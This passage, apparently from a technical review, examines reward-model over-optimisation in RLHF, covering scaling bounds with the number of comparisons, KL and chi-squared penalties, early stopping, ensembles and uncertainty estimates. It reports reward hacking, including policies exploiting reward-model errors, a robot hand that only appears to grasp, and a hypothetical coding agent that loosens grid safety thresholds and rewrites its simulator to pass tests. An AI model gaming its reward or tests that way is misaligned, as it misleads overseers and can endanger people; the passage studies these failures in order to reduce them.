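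The smallest policy moved furthest and over-optimised almost at once, while the largest was more resistant. This is compatible with the finding that larger policies peak at the same point, because with DPO the policy is also the reward model. Enlarging one enlarges the other, and Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models help.

The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$, which is the shape of the best-of-N formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore confirm that the win rate rises and then falls, but not that it follows the reinforcement learning formula.

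Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the huge number of outputs that appear in no comparison. Suppose there are three possible answers to a prompt, and judges have compared only the first two, each of which has won once. If the reference policy finds those two equally likely, DPO's best fit requires only that they stay equally likely. A policy that gives each of them half the time therefore fits the comparisons no better than one that almost always gives the third answer.

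They also trained a small network on a toy problem with a single comparison between two sequences of choices. All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences that were not in the data. A separate reward model can also overrate unfamiliar outputs because the comparisons don't cover them, but the developer can at least see its scores before the policy changes.

### Newer models and the threshold of 2,000

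Researchers have found over-optimisation again in most places they have looked for it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the gold-model experiment with openly available models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the learned reward models had 7 million to 1.3 billion, and the standard dataset covered 46,000 prompts. Single reward models still led to over-optimisation, and combining several reduced it.

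More recent papers report over-optimisation in other settings. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary learned reward did much worse without a KL penalty than with one. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces one case to a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

The most relevant evidence on the threshold of 2,000 comparisons is from Aouad and colleagues, who reran the design of Gao and colleagues with newer models. Their learned reward models were Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, which are much better pretrained than GPT-3 models of similar size. For each reward model, they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 draws. This peak rose smoothly as the number of comparisons increased from 600 to 300,000, with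 no sign of a jump near 2,000.

This makes a universal threshold unlikely, but the evidence at the low end is thin. Given how the researchers spaced the ten models behind their main curve, only about three can have had 2,000 comparisons or fewer. They also collected 300 comparisons for each prompt, so 600 comparisons covered only two prompts and a single training step. Because the curve's starting level is a free parameter, a good fit shows that improvement was gradual but doesn't show that 600 comparisons were enough to be useful.

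The threshold of 2,000 comparisons comes from one set of GPT-3 models and one mixture of prompts, and theory gives a reason to expect it to differ for other models. In the linear model, the number of comparisons needed is proportional to the number of features, so a pretrained model that already represents quality in a few features needs fewer comparisons to make useful predictions. A developer with a modern pretrained model may well get a useful reward model from fewer than 2,000 comparisons, but should check this on held-back data before optimising against it.

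### What a gold reward model can and cannot measure

Nearly all the numerical evidence on this question depends on gold reward models, and it is hard to see how else anyone could have collected it. A gold model can label 300,000 pairs, which would take people many thousands of hours, and then score thousands of answers to every test prompt. Its judgements are the same each time, so they add no noise to the true reward. Researchers can also vary one factor, such as the number of comparisons, while keeping the gold model fixed.

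Consistent labels are unrealistic, since human judges disagree on about a quarter of pairs. Coste and colleagues imitated this disagreement by flipping 25% of the labels. Aouad and colleagues instead drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed about a third of them. The true reward still rose with the number of comparisons, although the smooth curve fitted slightly less well.

Random flips do not reproduce the mistakes that people share, such as choosing what only appears to be good. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, and cite a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. Such behaviour cannot count as a failure in a gold-model experiment, because whatever the gold model prefers is good by definition.

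The riddle shows the same problem on a small scale. The gold model scored the pothole at 0.55 and the sponge, the right answer, at 0.48. By the experiment's measure, the answer improved when the number of draws rose from 10 to 30,000.

Gold and learned reward models may also make the same mistakes, since both are language models. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models for both and warned that their results might not carry over to people for this reason. If both models overrate some kind of answer, the experiment will show an improvement where a person would see a decline. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model from a different family, Meta's Llama, which probably reduces this overlap without removing it. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, which raises a similar concern.

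A gold model is also least reliable where over-optimisation is worst, because it was itself trained on a limited set of human comparisons and has to extrapolate when a policy starts producing strange text. The human judgements collected by Stiennon and colleagues confirm that the fall in quality is real and not a quirk of gold models. But they come from one task and one reward model, so they cannot confirm where the peak lies for a given number of comparisons. If the gold model shares mistakes with the reward model being optimised, and these hide part of the decline, policies trained on human comparisons will peak earlier than the gold-model curves suggest.

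## How much optimisation a given number of comparisons supports

Aouad and colleagues derived a formula that links the number of comparisons to the amount of useful optimisation. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL budget, the largest KL divergence from the reference policy that the optimiser may use. Apart from constants, the greatest achievable gain in true reward is

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}.$$

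The smaller of $K$ and $\log M$ sets the limit. The policy leaves some of the evidence unused if $K$ is far below $\log M$, and no evidence supports the extra optimisation if $K$ is far above it. The budget should therefore grow only as the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

### The model behind the formula

The theory treats optimisation as picking one output from a large set. Each output's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each output relevant with probability $p$, and the policy must choose a relevant one. Judges compare $M$ pairs of outputs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt.

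The reference policy takes no account of the rewards, so its outputs average $\mu$. The optimised policy can use all the judges' answers, and its gain $\Delta$ is the amount by which its average true reward exceeds $\mu$. Aouad and colleagues proved that

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

whatever method turns the comparisons into a policy. The limit is the same whether judges always pick the better output or make mistakes in line with the Bradley-Terry model.

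### Why the KL budget limits the gain

The first half of the proof uses a fact from the derivation of the ideal policy. Under a KL penalty, no policy can push the objective above $\beta\log Z$. Dividing by $\beta$ and writing $f$ for $r/\beta$ gives the entropy inequality, which holds for any function $f$ with a finite right-hand side:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]\le D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{f}\right].$$

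Now let $f=t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the true reward of the chosen output and $t$ is any positive number. The left side becomes $t\Delta$. Under the reference policy $R$ is normal, so the average of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ is $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Dividing by $t$ gives

$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, had already proved this limit for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, found the exact gain for every distribution. To derive it, write the reward in terms of the ideal policy, as DPO does, average it under each policy, and subtract:

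$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]=\beta\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*)\right].$$

For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest possible gain in expected reward from a KL budget $K$ is exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. In tests on safety and summarisation, best-of-N came close to the exact limit, while two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short. A trained policy may therefore gain much less from a given KL budget than the formula allows.

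### Why the number of comparisons limits the gain

The second half of the proof uses the fact that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ outputs. The comparisons give no information about any other output, so its expected reward remains $\mu$. The policy therefore can't do better than to pick the best relevant output that judges have compared.

Let $Z$ now be the amount by which that output's true reward exceeds $\mu$, or zero if none of them does. The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, and on average at most $2pM$ of the compared outputs are relevant, so

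$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{tZ}\right]\le 1+2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}\le(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

Since $e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]}$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]$, taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives the same expression as before, with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$. Its smallest value over $t$ is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

This argument is generous to the data, because it treats a comparison as if it revealed the exact rewards of both outputs.

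### A method that comes close to the limit

Aouad and colleagues also constructed a dataset and a policy that achieve a gain of the same order:

1. Choose about $\sqrt{2M}$ outputs and compare every pair once. If the answers are never wrong, they give a complete ranking.
2. When a prompt arrives, find the outputs on this list that are relevant to it.
3. Draw up to $e^K$ of them at random and return the highest-ranked.

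The last step is best-of-N with $N=e^K$, or with however many relevant outputs there are if that is fewer. Its KL divergence is at most $\log N$, so it stays within the budget. The best of $N$ normal draws is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average when $N$ is large, which gives a gain of about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}.$$

The logarithm of $\sqrt{2M}$ is half that of $2M$, so when comparisons are the limiting factor and $M$ is large, the gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the upper limit.

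If judges make mistakes, the method ranks outputs by their share of wins. The resulting loss shrinks to zero as the list grows, but the proof's estimate of it is far larger than the real loss would be. If the rewards have a standard deviation of one Bradley-Terry point, the estimate stays above $\sigma$ until there are more than $10^{70}$ comparisons. With only 300,000 comparisons, the list has 774 outputs, and each output's share of wins already has a standard error of at most 1.8 percentage points.

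### What the formula implies in numbers

The table assumes that every output is relevant ($p=1$), that judges make no mistakes and that the KL budget is large enough not to matter:

| Comparisons | Upper limit on the gain | Outputs ranked | Gain from the ranking method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.07σ | 63 | 2.34σ |
| 20,000 | 4.60σ | 200 | 2.75σ |
| 300,000 | 5.16σ | 774 | 3.17σ |

Going from 2,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the upper limit by 27%. The simpler formula $\sqrt{\log M}$ gives 29%. The ranking method gains slightly more, 35%, because $\sqrt{2\log N}$ overstates the best of a small number of draws. Doubling the gain requires quadrupling the logarithm, which takes about $M^4$ comparisons, or 16 trillion when starting from 2,000.

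With $p=1$, the matching KL budget, $\log M$, rises from 7.6 to 12.6 nats. For best-of-N, this would let $N$ grow in proportion to $M$, whereas the ranking method only lets it grow in proportion to $\sqrt M$.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives a third estimate, which doesn't assume that rewards are normal or independent. It starts from $\varepsilon$, the reward model's typical error on the reference policy's outputs. Best-of-N makes any output at most $N$ times as likely, so the average squared error on the chosen outputs is at most $N\varepsilon^2$, and the typical error is at most $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$. A larger $N$ also makes it more likely that the draws include a good output. The $N$ that best balances these two effects is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$, ignoring logarithms. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt M$, as it does in the linear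 model, $N$ should grow only as $M^{1/3}$.

For 150 times as many comparisons, the three rules allow 150, 12 and 5 times as many draws, or about 5.0, 2.5 and 1.7 extra nats. Under all three, the budget grows with $\log M$, but at different rates.

None of these results gives a safe number of nats for a particular dataset, partly because nobody knows $p$. If only one output in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt, $\log(pM)$ for 2,000 comparisons is 0.7 nats, compared with 7.6 if every output is relevant. More data would also help more in that case, since the upper limit on the gain doubles from 1.79σ at 2,000 comparisons to 3.58σ at 300,000. It is safer to use the formula only to estimate how much further optimisation can go as comparisons are added. A developer could measure how many nats of optimisation it takes for the true reward to peak with the current dataset, and then add no more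 than 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in comparisons.

### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on the same reward models that had shown no jump near 2,000 comparisons. The comparisons came from 1,000 prompts that people had sent to a public chatbot comparison site, about a third of them on coding. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 answers to each prompt, and the 70-billion-parameter gold model compared the answers in pairs, using each at most once.

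The researchers measured each reward model's peak on 128 new prompts, both under best-of-N and for the ideal policy under a KL penalty. They approximated the ideal policy by reweighting the 8,192 answers to each prompt that they had used for best-of-N.

For each setting, they fitted curves of the form $a+b\,f(M)$ to the peaks of ten reward models. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the peaks that each curve accounts for, in four of the ten settings:

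| Parameters | Labels | Optimiser | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noiseless | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Noiseless | Ideal policy | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The gain clearly does not grow in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is much weaker. Statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger reward models when the labels were noiseless. For the smallest model, they found no difference ($p=1.000$ with noiseless labels), and $\log M$ fitted slightly better with noisy labels.

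The $\log M$ and $\sqrt{\log M}$ curves are hard to tell apart because they have nearly the same shape over this range. If they agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. From 300,000 to 300 million comparisons, $\log M$ then predicts a gain about 30% larger than $\sqrt{\log M}$ does. None of the four curves levels off completely, but the experiment doesn't rule out a ceiling.

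The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, so the fits cannot separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more prompts. More comparisons on the same prompts might help less. The fits also cover only the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so the advice on how to set $K$ rests on the theory. Best-of-N with 8,192 draws reaches a KL divergence of at most 8.0 nats, well short of the 12.6 that $\log M$ would suggest for the largest dataset.

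### When outputs resemble one another

The model's most important assumption is that outputs are unrelated. An output that no judge has compared therefore has an expected reward of $\mu$, whatever the data contain. All the test prompts were new, so no judge had compared any answers to them, and the theory taken literally predicts no gain.

The theory fits poorly even for the answers used in training. Each appeared in only one comparison, and the better of two normal draws averages only 0.56σ above the mean. Without generalisation, adding more separate pairs could not raise the gain above that. The real reward models improved with more data because they learned which features make an answer good.

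The model may still be reasonable if an "output" stands for a kind of answer that can suit many prompts, such as a short worked example. Aouad and colleagues describe $p$ as a rough measure of how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another.

Generalisation can also break the upper limit set by the number of comparisons. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of ten known features and is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one Bradley-Terry point. By the formula $4d/m$, 1,000 comparisons give an estimate of the difference between two outputs with a typical error of about 0.2. The best of a million draws, chosen using these estimates, then has a true reward of about 4.8σ, which is above the limit of 3.9σ for 1,000 comparisons with $p=1$. The KL limit still holds in this example.

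The slow growth in the experiment is therefore best seen as a pattern in one set of measurements, which the theory makes plausible but does not really explain.

### Other assumptions

The rewards need not be normally distributed, because both halves of the proof require only that their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores of 8,192 answers to each of four test prompts. The four distributions were not quite normal, with a skew towards low scores, but the formula still fitted the experiment well.

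The formula would change if the reward distribution had a heavier upper tail. If the chance of a very high reward falls off exponentially, the highest reward among $n$ draws grows as $\log n$ instead of $\sqrt{\log n}$, and the gain could grow as $\log M$. The results for the smallest reward model are compatible with either formula.

The theory also requires the pairs to be fixed in advance, and selecting them actively could produce a different curve. The experiment used a gold reward model instead of human judges, so it has the usual weaknesses of that method. It also did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, so it does not show how much of the predicted gain a real training run would achieve.

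### Why a correct Bayesian average gives a plateau

The formula predicts that the true reward levels off once $K$ passes the limit set by the data, whereas Gao and colleagues saw it fall. The difference lies in the learned reward. For their construction, Aouad and colleagues set each output's learned reward to its expected true reward given all the comparisons:

$$\hat r_i=\mathbb{E}[R_i\mid\text{comparisons}].$$

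The learned reward is a Bayesian average, based on a prior belief and the judges' answers. If the prior and the model of the judges' mistakes are both correct, the average true reward of any policy that relies on these comparisons equals its average learned reward, so an optimiser that raises the average learned reward raises the average true reward by the same amount. A larger KL budget only gives the optimiser more policies to choose from, so the gain cannot fall. Once the policy always picks the relevant output with the highest learned reward, a larger budget has no further effect.

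In the example with independent normal errors of variance 1, the chosen output's true reward averaged half its learned reward. A Bayesian average corrects for this by halving every score.

When some outputs have much less evidence than others, the correction also changes which output scores highest. In the three-option example, a single lucky win gave option 3 an infinite score. Suppose instead that the prior for its reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that option 1 is known to have a reward of 1. The win then raises option 3's expected reward only to about 0.6, so option 1 stays ahead.

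Ordinary reward models fit one set of network weights instead of calculating this average, and nothing ensures that their scores for unfamiliar outputs return to a sensible prior. The formula only limits the best achievable result, so a fall in the true reward does not contradict it. But such a fall is a sign that the learned rewards are not correct Bayesian averages.

### When too little information is worse than none

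The plateau also depends on the starting point. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the reference policy is no better than a random choice among relevant outputs, so a policy that learns nothing useful does no worse than the reference policy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a similar model in which such a policy can do much worse than the reference policy.

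They consider a highly capable agent that maximises a learned reward for outcomes in the world. Most of the outcomes it could bring about are bad, but an agent that knows nothing about the world is harmless. For example, a robot with random controls just falls over. In one of their examples, a coding agent manages an energy grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated tests. It might loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and rewrite the simulator, which risks a catastrophic blackout.

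Suppose the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Marklund and colleagues prove that keeping the agent's average true reward above a safety threshold $v$ requires a learned reward with at least

$$\frac1a\left[v\log_2\frac vb+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-b}\right]$$

bits of information about the true reward. Here $a$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, taking the most attainable one. The number $b$ is the average true reward from optimising an arbitrary reward, plus half its standard deviation. The factor $1/a$ appears because nobody knows in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the learned reward has to identify about $1/a$ safe ones.

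With $v=0.5$ and $b=0.01$, the bracket is about 2.3 bits. If $a$ is one in a million, the learned reward needs 2.3 million bits. The answer to a comparison carries at most one bit, so this requires at least 2.3 million comparisons. The share $p$ has a similar role in the formula of Aouad and colleagues. With $p$ at one in a million, a gain of 2σ requires at least 3.2 million comparisons.

Generalisation could reduce these numbers. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same reward, where $a$ becomes the chance that the agent can reach a given group. They argue that generalisation helps little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That is a strong assumption. If a group instead has 1,000 outcomes, each independently attainable with probability 1/1,000, the agent can reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and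 the factor $1/a$ falls from 1,000 for a single outcome to about 1.6 for the group.

A Bayesian average helps here too, but does not guarantee safety. Marklund and colleagues prove that replacing a learned reward with the expected true reward, given that learned reward, never makes the agent's average result worse. With too few bits, the agent can still do worse than if it had done nothing, because its reward scores each outcome separately and leaves out that ordinary behaviour tends to lead to good outcomes. Language models resemble this case in one respect, since the reference policy writes far better text than a random string of words. An optimiser that moves away from that policy on weak evidence can therefore make the text worse.

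Limited optimisation can still help. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits are available, some learned reward and some amount of optimisation will beat the uninformed starting point, provided only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. The proof uses a learned reward made of a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus independent noise, for which the first small step of optimisation always helps on average. The theorem does not cover every learned reward, because optimising one with systematic errors can lower true value from the start. It also gives no figure for how much optimisation is safe.

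## Limiting the optimiser when comparisons are few

A developer who cannot collect more comparisons can still limit the optimiser by stopping it earlier, penalising it for moving away from the reference policy, or making it avoid outputs whose scores are uncertain. Each of these limits also prevents some real improvement, because it rules out some outputs whose high scores are accurate.

### KL penalties and early stopping

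Gao and colleagues tried several strengths of the KL penalty with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, the true reward was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping an unpenalised run early would. The penalty also raised the learned reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the learned and the true reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

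In later experiments by Coste and colleagues, in which 25% of the labels were wrong, a strong enough KL penalty eliminated over-optimisation of a single reward model, but the true reward was significantly lower. Neither this result nor the poor performance without a penalty in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* shows that a penalty is better than early stopping, because an unpenalised run of fixed length may continue past the point where true reward peaks.

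One argument for the penalty is that a policy saved partway through a run may not be the best one available at its KL divergence. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Helping or Herding?*, and they therefore trained a separate policy for each penalty strength until it roughly stopped changing. But in Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty raised only the learned reward at a given KL divergence. Early stopping also takes less computation to tune, because one run provides many saved policies to choose from, while each penalty strength needs its own run.

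### Choosing where to stop

Stopping somewhat too early costs little. The table uses Gao and colleagues' two formulas to calculate how much of the greatest possible gain in true reward remains if the optimiser stops before or after the peak:

| KL divergence, compared with the peak | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| One half | 91% | 95% |
| Twice | 83% | 92% |
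| Four times | 0% | 61% |

In the earlier example where best-of-N peaked at about 1,400 draws, 12 draws would give three quarters of the peak gain and 61 would give 91%. A developer who is unsure where the peak is should therefore err towards stopping early.

To find the peak, the developer needs judgements of what the optimised policies actually write, which comparisons held back from training do not contain. The reserve is therefore a budget of judging time:

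1. Save the policy at several points, such as 2, 4, 8 and 16 nats.
2. Have each saved policy answer the same new prompts.
3. Ask judges to compare each policy's answers with those of the policy saved just before it, without telling them which is which.
4. Stop at the first policy that does not clearly beat the one before it, and keep the earlier one.

Comparing the saved policies directly takes fewer judgements than comparing each with the reference policy. Suppose one policy beats the reference policy 65% of the time and a more optimised one beats it 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first beats the second about 60% of the time, and about 65 direct comparisons are enough to show with 95% confidence that it is better. Comparing each with the reference policy would take about 260 in total. Close to the peak, neighbouring policies are nearly tied and the test may pick the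 wrong one, but little is lost if it does.

Four such tests with 100 judgements each use 400 comparisons, which leaves 1,600 of a 2,000-comparison dataset for the reward model. If the achievable gain grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$ with the number of comparisons $M$, holding back those 400 lowers the gain by only about 1.5%, so even a developer with few comparisons can probably set some aside for testing.

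One batch of answers is enough to test best-of-N for every N smaller than the batch. Coste and colleagues sort a batch of $B$ answers by learned reward and weight each one by the chance that it would have the highest reward among $N$ answers drawn from the batch. The answer in position $i$ from the bottom has a weight of $\binom{i-1}{N-1}/\binom{B}{N}$. With a batch of 100 and $N=10$, the top answer has a weight of 10% and the next a weight of 9.1%. The same judgements can then be reused for several values of $N$.

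A second reward model can partly replace the judges. In an experiment described by Eisenstein and colleagues, Bai and co-workers split their comparisons in two, optimised a policy against a reward model trained on one half, and scored the results with a model trained on the other. The two models' scores diverged as the policy changed. But both models started from language models with the same pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that such pairs share errors, so the second model probably missed part of the problem. The split also halves the data for the first model, which would lower its accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points on Stiennon and colleagues' learning curve.

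### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same output. If their errors differ, disagreement between them is a warning that a score is unreliable. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ of $k$ reward models:

$$r_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i r_i,\qquad r_{\text{worst}}=\min_i r_i,\qquad r_{\text{var}}=r_{\text{mean}}-\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_i (r_i-r_{\text{mean}})^2.$$

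The third rule subtracts the variance of the scores, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Here are the three rules applied to invented scores, with $\lambda=0.5$:

| Output | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a good answer | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| B, a poor answer that one model overrates | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 5.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
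| C, a poor answer that all five overrate | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Between A and B, the mean chooses B and the other two rules correctly choose A. All three rules prefer C to both.

The scores must also have comparable levels. Because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, one reward model might score every answer to a prompt 3 points lower than the others, and the worst-case rule would then use only that model's scores. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

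Coste and colleagues trained five reward models with 44 million parameters on the same comparisons. The models differed only in the random starting weights of their final layer and in the order of the data. With best-of-N and up to 12,500 draws, all three rules (mean, worst-case and variance-penalised) gave a final true reward up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models. When 25% of the labels were wrong, the advantage rose to about 75%. The mean over-optimised when trained with these wrong labels, but the worst-case and variance-penalised rules did not over-optimise in either case.

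With reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated the rest without a notable loss of true reward. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large. Ensembles of four or five reward models worked clearly better than ensembles of three, and ensembles also helped with larger reward models or more comparisons.

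Using an ensemble therefore sacrificed little improvement in these experiments, although the worst-case rule can reject a good output because of one low score. Eisenstein and colleagues found that rule inferior to the others overall. The larger drawback is the extra computing, since every output needs five scores. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less computing because their members share most of one network. It cites a comparison in which ensembles whose members had their own LoRA adapters (small sets of add-on weights) were less prone to over-optimisation than ensembles whose members differed only in their final layer.

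### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using real human comparisons instead of a gold reward model's labels. They pretrained five language models from scratch, differing only in random seed, and turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary comparisons, but two with different pretraining picked a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time.

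Pretraining is a useful source of variety in an ensemble of reward models. On summaries, best-of-N with a single reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time on average, as judged by a larger reward model. An ensemble of five reward models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and five with different pretraining raised it to 90%. In reinforcement learning, the scores given by the larger model still fell in some runs, most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles of differently pretrained models. Declines were more common when a separate language model was the judge, probably because the larger reward model had been trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles.

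The researchers also found five changes in the policies' outputs that no ensemble prevented. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after optimisation about half of the answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much text from the original post. When the policies were optimised for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

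Reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to extrapolate in the same direction, so they can give similar scores to outputs far from anything in the data, as with output C in the table. In the earlier example of summary lengths, all five models could overrate an 80-word summary.

### Uncertainty from a single reward model

A single reward model can also measure how unfamiliar an output is. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use the embedding $e$ that the network computes just before its final layer. The uncertainty is

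$$b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1}e},$$

where $M$ adds up $ee^\top$ over all the outputs in the comparisons, plus a small constant on the diagonal, and $b$ sets the confidence level. An output gets a high uncertainty if it depends on features that were rare in the data. This is close to the measure behind the theory of pessimism, and it needs only one reward model.

Zhang and colleagues account for this uncertainty by finding the single set of plausible weights that is worst for the policy as a whole, measured against a set of acceptable reference answers. This lets errors cancel across outputs. Suppose a feature equals 1 in half of a policy's outputs and −1 in the other half. An error in the feature's weight that lowers one group's reward raises the other's by the same amount, so the policy's average reward doesn't change. A separate penalty for each output would lower both groups' rewards. Zhang and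 colleagues proved that their method is less pessimistic than separate penalties, so it forgoes less improvement, and they report better policies for summaries and dialogue in human-assisted evaluations.

However, the formula measures only uncertainty about the final layer's weights. If length were the only feature, an 80-word summary would have 2.7 times the uncertainty of a 30-word one. Both uncertainties would shrink towards zero as judges compared more short summaries, even though the reward model would still be wrong about the long one.

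### Bayesian reward models

More recent methods build the uncertainty into the reward model's training. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train a network to give a probability that one output beats another, together with a level of confidence. A penalty of weight $w$ pulls both towards a prior belief under which every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. For a single comparison considered in isolation, the best-fitting probability that the observed winner wins is

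$$\frac{1+1/w}{2+1/w}.$$

With $w=1$, the estimated probability that the winner of a single comparison would win again is two thirds, a score difference of 0.69. With $w=0.1$, it is 92%, a difference of 2.4. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would make the difference infinite. A smaller $w$ lets the optimiser gain more when the winner really is much better, but gives more weight to a lucky win.

The network can also read a few example comparisons along with each prompt and adapt its scores to them. More examples raised its accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, from 60.5% to 70.8%. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, a policy trained on its scores was over 2.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained with a program that checks the answers. Hong and colleagues' formula only keeps the scores of compared pairs finite, so outputs unlike any in the data could still get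 scores that are much too high. The formula therefore does not guarantee against over-optimisation, although they present it as doing so.

The reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO compares each output's score with the scores of other outputs for the same prompt. It treats reliable and unreliable scores alike, so a few bad scores can have a large influence on the policy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) estimates a range for each reward and uses the uncertainty to adjust how much each output counts in training. On three datasets, this reduced the exploitation of reward errors and produced better policies than standard GRPO.

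The benefit of steering the optimiser away from uncertain outputs depends on how good the uncertainty estimates are, which *RewardUQ* (2026) compares across designs and training settings. The optimiser will avoid unusual but excellent outputs if their estimated uncertainty is too high, and nothing in the estimate will deter it from bad outputs whose uncertainty is underestimated.

### Why a chi-squared penalty is stronger

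A penalty on the policy's movement can provide some pessimism without any estimate of uncertainty. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak for this purpose. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's typical error on the reference policy's outputs. Its average error on a new policy's outputs is then at most $\varepsilon\sqrt C$, where

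$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

$C$ is how many times likelier the new policy's outputs are than under the reference policy, on average. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so very large ratios affect it much less. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, the policy gave a 1% probability to outputs that had a one-in-a-billion probability under the reference policy. Its KL divergence was only 0.15 nats, but $C$ is about 100,000, so the average error could be up to about 300 times $\varepsilon$.

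The chi-squared divergence is $(C-1)/2$, so penalising it directly limits how much the reward model's errors can grow. The ideal policy also changes. Under a KL penalty, an output's probability grows exponentially with its learned reward. Under a chi-squared penalty it grows only in a straight line:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\!\left(0,\frac{r(x,y)-c}{\beta}\right),$$

where $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

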